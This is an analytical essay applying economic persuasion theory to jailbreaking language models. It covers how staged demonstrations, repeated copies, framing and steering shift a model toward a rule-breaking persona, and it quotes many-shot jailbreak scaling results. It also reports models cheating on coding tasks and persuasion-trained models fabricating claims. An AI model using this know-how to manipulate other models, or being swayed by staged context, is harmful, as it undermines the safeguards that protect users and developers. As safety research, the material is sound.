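Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Where the sender can't commit, the theory still gives an upper bound on how well the sender can do, because no other form of communication would serve the sender better under the same prior and preferences.

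The loss from weaker commitment can be sudden. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and can influence its contents with some probability. In the prosecutor example, suppose the prosecutor can secretly turn a certain share of reports into accusations. If that share is at most three in seven, a stricter investigation can compensate, and the judge still convicts 60% of the time. Above three in seven, even a perfect investigation can't make an accusation credible, and convictions drop to zero.

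Without commitment, communication is cheap talk: the sender knows the state and can send any message, true or false, without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse the case in which the state is a number and the two parties want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the number, and under some further assumptions the receiver learns more when their preferences are closer. The receiver believes a message only if the sender would have no reason to send it falsely. The prosecutor would always claim guilt, so the judge ignores the claim and acquits everyone. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare this with a prosecutor who can commit but can't randomise, and who gets 30% of defendants convicted, the same as under full disclosure. They prove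 that, apart from knife-edge cases, commitment is valuable exactly when a committed sender's best rule has to randomise.

A sender who wants the same thing in every state can sometimes gain credibility by giving worse information. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, and 0 if neither passes. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is the good one. If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Instead, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure that it is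 good, and willing to toss a coin between passing it and doing nothing. Both recommendations are now worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to lie. If the think tank could commit to this way of recommending, the lawmaker could follow its recommendations every time, and it would average 5/3. On the graph, this kind of sender can use only horizontal lines under cheap talk.

Another body of work assumes that the sender can hide evidence but can't fake it. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a seller has data about a product and decides what to show a buyer. Suppose the data are a quality score from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 shows it, so silence means 9 or less. A seller with a 9 then wants to show it too, and so on down the scale until silence means a 1. Economists call this unravelling, and Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument. The receiver's suspicion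 of silence limits the sender, so a prosecutor who already knew the truth could get only the guilty convicted. This works only if the buyer can tell that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The seller then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown. A buyer who mistook the facts shown for a random sample would overrate the product.

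### When the two parties start from different beliefs

The p/t ceiling assumes that the receiver's prior is correct. If the judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty but the true figure is 60%, the same investigation accuses all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, and she convicts 77% of defendants. Her posteriors average out to her prior only when weighted by how often she expects each message.

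Alonso and Câmara show how a sender can exploit such a disagreement. They return to the politician and the bureaucrat, but now effort equals the bureaucrat's estimate of the project's value, which can be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat gives these values probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7. The politician gives them 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1, and so expects full disclosure to reduce effort. The politician's best trial shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5, and otherwise it rises to 1.83. The bureaucrat gives the rise a probability of 60%, which keeps the average at 1.7. The politician gives it 90%, and so expects average effort to increase to 1.8.

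Alonso and Câmara conclude that a sender gains no additional ways to persuade when the receiver has different prior beliefs. The disagreement only changes how often the sender expects each outcome. This holds as long as both parties agree on how likely each message is in each state and neither rules out a state that the other thinks possible, because one party's posterior then determines the other's, whatever the signalling rule.

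A sender can lose much more by not knowing the receiver's prior. Li and Lin (2025) point out in *Learning to Design Information* that a rule that is optimal for one prior can do arbitrarily badly under a very similar one. If the judge's prior is 29% instead of 30%, an accusation under the prosecutor's best rule leaves her 48.8% sure of guilt, and convictions fall from 60% to zero. A prosecutor who allows for this and accuses slightly fewer innocent people still gets 58.6%. Extra information can have a similar effect. The best rule leaves the judge exactly at her threshold after an accusation, so the slightest further evidence of innocence would make her acquit. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) therefore models a sender who judges each rule by its worst outcome if the receiver learns more than the sender intended.

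## Does the theory of persuasion apply to a prompt and a model?

The theory of persuasion applies only partly to a prompt and a model. A language model updates enough like the judge that much of the arithmetic still applies. But the limits on what the prosecutor can achieve come from the judge's knowledge of how the prosecutor selects evidence, and a model usually has no information about how the prompt's writer chose what to include.

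### What counts as the state

A defendant's guilt is a fact about the past, so an innocent defendant stays innocent even if the trial convinces the judge otherwise. The obvious counterpart in a chat is the persona behind the Assistant's lines, but often there is no fact about that persona until the context settles it, just as there was no object behind the model's answers in the game of twenty questions. A model that becomes sure it is writing the lines of the rule-breaking persona, R, makes that belief true by writing R's lines.

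Some prompt writers are also entitled to choose the state. A games company whose system prompt turns the Assistant into a pirate is deciding who the character is, not offering evidence about a hidden fact. A model that treated the instruction as sceptically as a judge treats evidence would be no use to the company. So changing a model's posterior isn't manipulation in itself, and to call it that we need a standard that the prompt writer doesn't control.

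One such standard is the character that the developer trained the model to play. Training settled this before the conversation began, so nothing a user writes can change it. The running example is easiest to interpret this way, with the model giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the character it is supposed to play is R, and 999 in 1,000 that it is the Assistant, A. The analogy is even closer for jailbreaks in which the model still plays the Assistant but is misled about the request. For example, whether the person asking about drug doses is a nurse is an ordinary fact that the user knows and the model doesn't.

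### What the prompt writer knows and can promise

An investigation is informative because its results depend on whether the defendant is guilty. Someone staging demonstrations would write the same five exchanges whichever persona was right. For a reader who knows this, the exchanges have a likelihood ratio of one and the posterior stays at 1 in 1,000. Under the p/t ceiling, a sender can bring R to even odds in at most 0.2% of cases, and could reach that limit only with text that depended on which persona was right.

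Prompt writers rarely commit to a text in advance. A user can try one text, read the reply and start a new conversation with another, and the model normally has no record of the failed attempts. An operator who publishes one system prompt and uses it for every customer comes closer to commitment. In the economic models, a sender who can't commit does worse because the receiver becomes suspicious. If the receiver isn't suspicious, being free to choose the text later can only help the sender.

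The receiver also acts differently. The prosecutor exploits the judge's threshold, but a model that samples its replies has no threshold. In the running example, its chance of granting the next request is 0.2 + 0.6 × P(R | context). Because this chance is linear in P(R | context), every signalling rule leaves the average chance at 20.1% against an informed model. The model does have a threshold if the software always picks the most probable reply.

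### What the model knows about the selection

In standard persuasion theory, the receiver sees the signalling rule. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, point out that with free-form text, specifying the rule and updating on it exactly becomes intractable. A chat model doesn't see the rule and relies instead on likelihoods learned from training text, which reflect how such text usually came about. A transcript in which an assistant grants every request usually did come from an assistant that grants every request. A likelihood ratio of four per demonstration may therefore be about right for transcripts found on the web, but quite wrong for one that somebody wrote to influence the model.

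Training text also includes frauds, propaganda and novels, so a model can learn that people stage things. But writers adapt to new readers. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. After ChatGPT's release, the listings contained more information that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. The increase was 0.143 bits, over 40% of the maximum possible, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational, and the increase doesn't mean that agents selected more of the products, but it does suggest that likelihoods learned from older listings can go out of date unnoticed.

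### Why the averaging constraint may not protect a model

The central argument has four premises:

- Text is no evidence about the right persona if its writer would have produced it whichever persona was right.
- A language model nevertheless updates on such text as if it had arisen naturally.
- The model's behaviour follows the resulting posterior.
- The writer can find text with a large enough apparent likelihood ratio.

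If all four hold, the writer can tip the model every time. A credulous receiver's posteriors don't have to average out to its prior, because the messages don't arrive at the rates it expects. In the running example, the model gives A about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing five grants in a row, but the writer supplies them in every conversation.

The first premise follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. The experiments on character traits support the third as a rough average. Whether the fourth holds depends on the model and on what the writer can find. The argument depends most on the second premise, but the controlled tests of it mostly concern factual claims, and models may not treat evidence about their own character in the same way.

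### Counting the same evidence several times

The ceiling can fail even if the receiver isn't completely credulous. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) study a receiver who knows exactly how reliable each signal is but wrongly treats the signals as independent given the state. In their main theorem, the sender can choose any target belief for each state, including confidence in the opposite of the truth. With enough suitably designed signals, the receiver's posterior lands as close to the target as the sender likes, in every state, with probability approaching 1 as the number of signals grows.

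Suppose that the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the sender provides three reports, each right two-thirds of the time. When the state is 1, the sender arranges for all three reports to say 1 half the time, and for only one of them to say 1 the other half. Each report still says 1 two-thirds of the time, as the receiver expects. But when two reports say 0 and one says 1, the receiver cancels one 0 against the 1 and ends up two-thirds sure that the state is 0. The sender does the reverse when the state is 0, so the receiver ends up two-thirds sure of the wrong state half the time. With a single report, this would happen only a third of the time, and with ten suitably arranged reports it can happen two-thirds of the time.

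Someone writing a jailbreak wants the same result in every state, and Levy and colleagues prove that copies of a single signal are enough in that case. Suppose a report always points to R when R is the right persona, and points to R with probability x when A is. Its likelihood ratio is 1/x, so a receiver who treats m copies as independent multiplies the odds of R by (1/x)ᵐ. The sender needs this factor to reach 999. With one copy, x can be at most 1 in 999. With five copies, x can be 25%, which makes each report about four times as likely under R as under A, the same ratio as one demonstration in the running example.

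| Receiver | What it misses | Cases in which R reaches even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | Nothing | At most 0.2% |
| Neglects correlation, 5 copies | That the reports are copies | 25% |
| Neglects correlation, 100 copies | That the reports are copies | 93% |
| Credulous, 5 staged demonstrations | That someone chose the text | 100% |

Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, because the sender can commit and the receiver notices no correlation at all.

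Some language models make this mistake much more than others. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether four models would accept false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims after reading one news report, and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints from different outlets, those rates rose to 71% and 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate did not rise significantly with the reprints (from 64% to 76%), and the note cut it to zero.

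Zero acceptance is too low for an informed receiver. Three copies provide only as much evidence as one report, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording, and still accepted 36% when a note said that they were rewrites of one story. It seems to respond strongly to any information it is given about sources, and otherwise to judge independence partly by wording.

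Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave newer models the whole rule. Each problem had a yes-or-no state and two sources with three reports each, and the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how much reports from the same source shared their errors. Some prompts also told the model to count each source only once, which is bad advice when the reports err independently. In that case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their mean squared distance from the correct posterior rose by 0.044. The increase would be almost exactly the same for a model that started from the correct answer and obeyed perfectly, so both models must have been very close to the correct answer without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better with the instruction when the reports from each source were copies, which suggests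 that it had been counting them more than once.

So at least some recent models can do an informed receiver's calculations when they are given the sender's rule, but a person writing a jailbreak has no reason to reveal it.

### Supplying the interpretation

A sender can also persuade a receiver by offering a new interpretation of the same evidence. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the receiver compares the sender's interpretation with her own default and adopts whichever makes the data more probable. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that the chance of success never changed and initially considers every value equally likely. She estimates that the sixth company has a 57% chance of success. A persuader then suggests that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the last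 three companies count, and her estimate rises to 80%. The data have a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's interpretation and 1.7% under the default, so she accepts the persuader's interpretation even though the default is true.

There is a limit to how far this can go, because a story that makes the data unsurprising also makes them less informative. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of a state ω is its prior times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the overall probability of the data. The probability in that state can't exceed one, and the sender's story must fit the data h at least as well as the default d. Therefore

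μ(ω) ≤ μ₀(ω) / P(h | d, μ₀) for every state ω

where μ₀ is the prior and μ is the posterior that the sender wants. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that there is a set of admissible stories with which the sender can induce μ if and only if this condition holds.

A persuader can raise a belief from 1 in 1,000 to 50% only if the data had a probability of at most 0.2% under the default. This could be an obstacle when a judge is looking at a few simple facts, but it hardly matters with a language model, because almost any passage of a few dozen words has a probability far below 0.2%. The result assumes a receiver who will entertain any story and never thinks of one herself, which describes a language model poorly. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that a longer record helps the persuader if it is open to interpretation.

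Anthropic stopped the wider misbehaviour by changing the training prompts to ask for cheating explicitly, a method called inoculation prompting. This shows how much an interpretation can affect a language model. Suppose a malicious character cheats on 80% of coding tasks unasked, and a helpful one on 1%. Unrequested cheating then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 80. If both characters cheat 95% of the time when asked, requested cheating leaves those odds unchanged.

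The technique works during training, but the same logic applies to a context. If the context includes a note that five exchanges come from a course on how assistants fail, those exchanges are no longer much evidence about this assistant. The explanation changes what models infer from identical behaviour, which counts against the idea that they are thoroughly credulous. That doesn't make them hard to manipulate, because whoever writes the context can usually write the explanation too. The explanation can also come before the behaviour. Aina's *Tailored Stories* analyses a sender who offers interpretations without knowing what the receiver will observe, which is roughly the position of someone writing a system prompt.

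### Framing

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) separates framing from signalling. Framing is a message that the sender picks before observing the state, so it can't depend on it. It sets the receiver's prior, not necessarily by Bayes' rule, and signals then update that prior as usual. A clothing brand's slogan is framing because it is the same for every product, while discounts that vary with quality are signals.

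Dütting and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that framing can have a large effect by changing the prior only slightly. Under the rule that is best for a prior of 30%, a judge whose prior is 29% convicts nobody. A style of argument that raised her prior by one point would get 60% of defendants convicted. The averaging constraint doesn't help her, because it only requires her posteriors to average out to whatever prior the framing produced.

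With a language model, framing is hard to separate from evidence, because the tone and setting of a prompt are tokens like any others and affect the posterior through the same likelihoods. Dütting and colleagues allow for something similar: a framing may work through Bayesian updating on a conventional association. In training text, for example, formal questions tend to get professional answers, so a formal prompt makes a professional persona more probable. But someone who adopts the tone for effect would do so whichever character the developer intended, so a reader who knew this would learn nothing about that character from the tone. Framing a model therefore means choosing text with a useful learned likelihood ratio, and it works because the model doesn't take into account that the text was chosen for its effect.

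### Learning the rule from experience

A receiver who doesn't know the signalling rule might be able to learn it. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who sees the true state after every round and counts how often each state has accompanied each signal. They prove that after k rounds, the sender loses at most a constant divided by √k compared with facing a receiver who knows the rule. The constant grows as the receiver's posteriors get closer to the point where she would change her action, so the bound is useless for the prosecutor's best rule, which leaves the judge at exactly 50%. However long the judge watches, her estimate after an accusation will be just below 50% about half the time, and she will then acquit, so the prosecutor would do better with a more revealing investigation.

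Little of this carries over to a deployed chat model. Its weights are fixed, nobody shows it the true state at the end of a conversation, and the next conversation usually starts from scratch. Developers can provide something like these rounds in further training, but attackers can then change their methods, which changes the rule. Attackers also get the feedback that the model lacks, because they can see from each reply whether the attempt worked.

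### Could a model recognise manipulation?

A capable model might not need anyone to tell it the rule, because it could work out for itself that someone staged the text. This is the best objection to the central argument, and in the running example it takes surprisingly little suspicion. Let s be the probability that the model initially gives to the exchanges being the work of someone who would write nothing but grants, whichever persona was right. The likelihood ratio of n grants is then

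[s + (1 − s) × 0.8ⁿ] / [s + (1 − s) × 0.2ⁿ]

With s = 0, this is 4ⁿ, as before. With s = 1%, it peaks at about 36 after four demonstrations, then falls back towards 1, because a long unbroken run of grants is a sign of staging. At its peak, it raises the posterior of R to only 3.5%. An initial suspicion of 1 in 5,000 is enough to keep the posterior of R below 50%.

A model that reasoned like this would become harder to persuade as the number of demonstrations increased. The data of Metales and colleagues show a hint of this. Llama 3.2's acceptance fell from 71% with three copies to 44% with ten, and phi4's fell from 90% to 50%. Suspicion is probably not the reason, because Llama 3.2's acceptance also fell to 40% when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. A longer prompt may be enough to lower acceptance. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts also ran past the length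 limit and counted as rejections.

It is also hard to know when to be suspicious. Suppose two sources agree, each is right 65% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the second source copied the first, a reader should be 65% sure of the answer. If the sources are independent, the reader should be 77.5% sure. The reports look the same in both cases, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports and their reliability can be right in both. A model therefore needs information about where the text came from, but the prompt writer may supply that too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models change how much weight they give evidence based on where it is said to come from, even when nothing in the transcript authenticates the claim.

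Language models can take other people's motives into account to some extent. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play an estimation game. The models changed their estimates more after secretly seeing another player's answer than after receiving that player's deliberate advice. In a second experiment, people with stated incentives recommended products. Models not trained for step-by-step reasoning discounted the recommendations much as a rational listener would, with correlations above 0.78, while reasoning models did so less reliably (0.32 to 0.72). But on 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives brought the models' responses substantially closer to a rational listener's. These models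 are old, and newer ones may well do better, but the result still suggests that a model that can reason about motives may not do so when nothing in the text points to them.

Models may also start with too little suspicion. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that aligned models attribute less malevolent motives to a whistleblower than people do. The low ratings matched what the researchers read from the models' internal states, so the models don't seem to have been hiding a darker view. The evidence covers only one whistleblower, but if the pattern is common, s could be very small.

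Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials. The juror was another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which started with a 10% belief in conviction. Before training, the two main prosecutor models raised this belief by 37 and 49 percentage points on average. After training, each raised it by 86 points. Their fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six. If the juror's 10% had been well founded, and it had understood that the prosecutor always wanted a conviction, its final belief could not have averaged 96%. The experiment does not cleanly test the averaging constraint, because the experimenters assigned the 10%, but it clearly shows a recent model failing to discount a one-sided source that made things up.

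Recognising manipulation protects a model only if it acts on that recognition. Shao and colleagues cite two studies in which models recognised cues about the origin or reliability of evidence but did not reliably use them. Recognition could also fail to protect a model if persona inference is right, because the model would then be predicting what the Assistant would write. Characters in fiction often fall for tricks that the reader sees through, so a model could represent the staging correctly and still predict that the Assistant will go along with it. To resist, the model would also have to predict that the Assistant will notice the staging and refuse.

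## How fast do demonstrations change a model's behaviour?

In the running example, which uses invented numbers, five demonstrations make the rule-breaking persona the more probable one. Three groups of researchers have measured how real models' behaviour changes with the number of demonstrations and fitted equations to the results. In models from 2023 and 2024, the change took from a few demonstrations to a couple of hundred, and later demonstrations seemed to have less effect than earlier ones. The few measurements on 2026 models are less consistent.

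### A power law in long prompts

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to several hundred demonstrations of an assistant behaving badly, then asked a new question. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently made it misbehave, from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies to harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the malign answers.

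Besides counting harmful replies, Anil and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply. This detects progress long before any harmful reply turns up in a sample. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, someone who samples a hundred replies will probably see nothing, but the negative log-probability falls by half, from 13.8 to 6.9. Its average followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

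average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−s) + F

C sets the height of the curve, the exponent s sets how fast it falls, and F is a floor. For example, with s = 0.5 and no floor, quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the negative log-probability. Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from context, so they needed fewer demonstrations.

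Anil and colleagues also tracked the curve during post-training. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning raised C, so that harmful replies started out less probable, but neither reduced s. They then trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested the supervised version with up to 30. Again C rose and s hardly changed. (They had more success with one way of modifying the prompt itself.)

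If there is no floor, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given probability is proportional to C^(1/s). If training doubles C, an attacker needs four times as many demonstrations when s is 0.5, and sixteen times as many when s is 0.25. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but a long enough prompt can still succeed.

The power law describes the data, but it cannot be right for very short prompts. As the number of demonstrations, n, approaches zero, the predicted probability of a harmful reply also approaches zero, whereas real models occasionally misbehave without any demonstrations. The formula also has no term that corresponds directly to a prior.

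### A law derived from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, started instead from an ideal Bayesian learner. Suppose that the learner considers several possible tasks, which could equally be personas. Task m has a prior probability of ρₘ and gives each demonstration a probability of Pₘ. If the demonstrations are identical and independent given the task, Bayes' rule makes the posterior of task m after n of them proportional to ρₘ × Pₘⁿ. Averaging the tasks' predictions with these weights gives the probability of seeing another such example:

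P(next example | n demonstrations) = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘⁿ

This is the calculation behind the running example. To fit real models, Arora and colleagues add an efficiency parameter, K, and replace n with K × n. A demonstration contains many tokens, and some demonstrations are more informative than others, so there is no reason for each to count as exactly one update. With two tasks, labelled + and −, the law becomes

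log-odds of + against − = log(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + K × n × log(P₊ / P₋)

The prior sets the starting log-odds, and K scales how much each demonstration adds. In the running example, K is 1. If K were 0.1, the rule-breaking persona would need 50 demonstrations instead of five to reach even odds.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers they had trained on the kind of synthetic text that Xie and colleagues designed. The text came from five sources in equal proportions, and the fitted priors were also roughly equal. The team then fitted several laws to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian law's typical error was 4.93% of the average probability, compared with 6.21% for the power law.

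This advantage is fragile. When Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 10% of the curve, the power law predicted better than the Bayesian law for the three largest of the five models. The advantage also depends on assuming that each task gives the same probability to examples from every other task. Without that assumption, the Bayesian law has many more parameters to fit, and its error was 0.1820, the highest of any law they tried.

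Tests on real models give little evidence about which law is right. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were factual and logical questions, three malign personality traits and a set of harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore conclude only that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

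The Bayesian law's error also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 405B, the error was between 0.008 and 0.015 on the personality questions but 0.35 on the harmful requests. For Llama 3.2 3B, the error on harmful requests was 0.81. The law describes yes-or-no answers very well but compliance with harmful requests quite badly, even though the measure of compliance was only the probability that the reply began with a set phrase.

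Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had no post-training, with the Instruct version. The Instruct model had lower fitted priors for the malign traits and for harmful compliance, but with enough demonstrations the posteriors levelled off near their maximum in both models. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning lowers the prior for harmful behaviour but doesn't stop the model learning it in context. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found about C and s.

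The stronger claim that only the prior changed doesn't fit the other parameters. For the three traits, K was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in the Instruct model, while for harmful requests it was 2.3 times higher. Each demonstration adds K × log(P₊ / P₋), so the speed of learning also depends on the fitted probabilities, which changed a lot too. Under the right trait, the Instruct model gave matching answers a probability of at least 98%, compared with 53% to 63% for the base model. The type of training may also matter. In the synthetic experiments, a method that trains a model to prefer one source's text over the others' changed the model's knowledge of every source, and all the laws then fitted worse.

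### Steering and the crossover point

Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations together with activation steering, which adds a multiple of a trait's vector to the model's activations. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait they tried 25 numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths. They averaged the probability of the trait-matching answer over 100 random sequences of questions, and then fitted four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages:

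log-odds of the trait = a × m + b + γ × n^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and b is the prior, the log-odds with no steering or demonstrations. The last term is the evidence from n demonstrations. If α is zero, every demonstration adds the same amount, γ, as in Arora and colleagues' law. If α is between zero and one, later demonstrations add less.

Bigelow and colleagues derive the last term from the earlier power laws. They assume that the negative log-probability of the nth demonstration shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α. The sum over n demonstrations is then roughly proportional to n^(1−α), and they use this sum as the accumulated evidence. The argument is loose, because the finished equation implies that the negative log-probability of each new demonstration eventually falls much faster than any power law, which contradicts the starting assumption.

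The steering term has a simpler basis, the assumption that the log-odds of a trait are a linear function of the activations. Adding m copies of a fixed vector then changes the log-odds by a × m, whatever the prompt. This is the same as multiplying the prior odds by e^(a × m), so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior. The model's answers alone can't confirm this description, because an extra piece of evidence with a fixed weight would affect them in the same way.

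The crossover point, n*, is the number of demonstrations at which the trait reaches even odds. Its log-odds are then zero, so

γ × (n*)^(1−α) = −(a × m + b)

n* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a × m + b is negative. If it is positive, the trait is already the more probable one without demonstrations.

In the running example, b is −6.9 (the logarithm of 1/999) and γ is 1.39 (the logarithm of 4). The table shows the posterior of the rule-breaking persona, R, when evidence adds up in full and when it adds up more slowly. In the last column, steering has also made the prior odds of R a thousand times smaller.

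| Demonstrations | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, steered against R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 7.4% | 0.008% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 94.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 51.2% |

Making R a thousand times rarer doubles the number of demonstrations it needs when α = 0, but quadruples that number, from about 25 to about 100, when α = 0.5. Slower accumulation therefore helps the defender in two ways, because the attacker needs more demonstrations to begin with and each reduction in the prior increases that number by more.

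Behaviour can change suddenly because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.27%, but one of 50% to 73%. A model can therefore seem unaffected by dozens of demonstrations and then change its answers over the next few. Near the crossover, a small change in steering strength can also change the answers abruptly. With 50 demonstrations, the steering in the last column cuts the posterior from 94.8% to 1.8%, but with no demonstrations it makes no visible difference.

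To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the missing values. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five traits, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B switched after only a few demonstrations, and the equation predicted its probabilities equally well (0.98). The fit was weaker for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

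These results are impressive for an equation with four parameters, but the test is easier than it sounds because the fitted data already included the same trait and the same numbers of demonstrations at other steering strengths. Many of the averages were also close to 100%, where any S-shaped curve would do well. The test doesn't measure how well short prompts predict behaviour in much longer ones, which is what a developer would want to know. The steering term also works only over a limited range. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed answers towards an even split between yes and no, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

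### Where the laws agree and disagree

Each of the three laws describes where a model's behaviour starts and how fast demonstrations change it. They all imply that a small change in initial behaviour can hide a large change in what the model is close to doing. Their symbols don't correspond exactly, and they make different predictions for long prompts.

| Law | What it predicts | Starting point | Speed | With very many demonstrations |
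| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anil and colleagues | Negative log-probability of the behaviour | C | s | Falls slowly towards the floor, F |
| Arora and colleagues | Probability of the next example | ρ₊ | K and P₊ / P₋ | Levels off at P₊ |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Log-odds of the trait | a × m + b | γ and α | Approaches certainty |

These curves can look very similar between one and about a hundred demonstrations, so a good fit in that range is weak evidence for any particular curve. The choice of curve matters more for forecasts. Suppose a model still refuses 1% of the time after 100 demonstrations. Under a power law with no floor and s = 0.5, reducing this to 0.1% takes about 10,000 demonstrations in total. Under Bigelow and colleagues' equation, with the running example's numbers and α = 0.5, going from 1% to 0.1% takes only a few dozen additional demonstrations.

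Later demonstrations may have less effect because they overlap with earlier ones. The fiftieth question about narcissism probably adds little to the first forty-nine. Averaging could also explain the pattern. If each prompt has its own crossover point, the average over many prompts climbs more gradually than any one of them, even if every prompt produces a sharp flip. Bigelow and colleagues note that their equation fits averages better than it fits the raw data. It is therefore a poor guide to the prompt an attacker would pick, which is likely to be one of the quickest to work.

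Slower accumulation also occurs outside personas. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses an equation of almost the same form, with the same formula for the crossover point, to describe how language models infer the structure of a graph from their context. But the equations suit uniform demonstrations much better than ordinary prose. *Stories in Space* (2026) finds that the rate at which evidence accumulates in free text varies enormously with the text, which makes the accumulation harder to model directly.

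Under Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the log-odds grow without limit as demonstrations are added. But *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) proves that, in a controlled setting, repeating a single assertion moves a model's internal state towards a limit that depends on the question, so some answers never change however many times the prompt repeats it. The two results are compatible if each demonstration contributes something new and the repetitions don't.

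The most serious limitation is that the laws allow only two outcomes. Most of the evidence for the crossover formula comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering yes-or-no questions, where a model either matches the trait or doesn't. A real chat model could also infer that somebody has staged the conversation, or that it is reading fiction. With a third possibility, the probability of the bad behaviour can rise and then fall, which none of the three equations allows when every demonstration shows the same behaviour.

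### Do current models follow the same pattern?

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Like the running example, their theory has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and demonstrations shift the odds between them. In the text version of the attack, the success rate rose steadily:

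| Harmful demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
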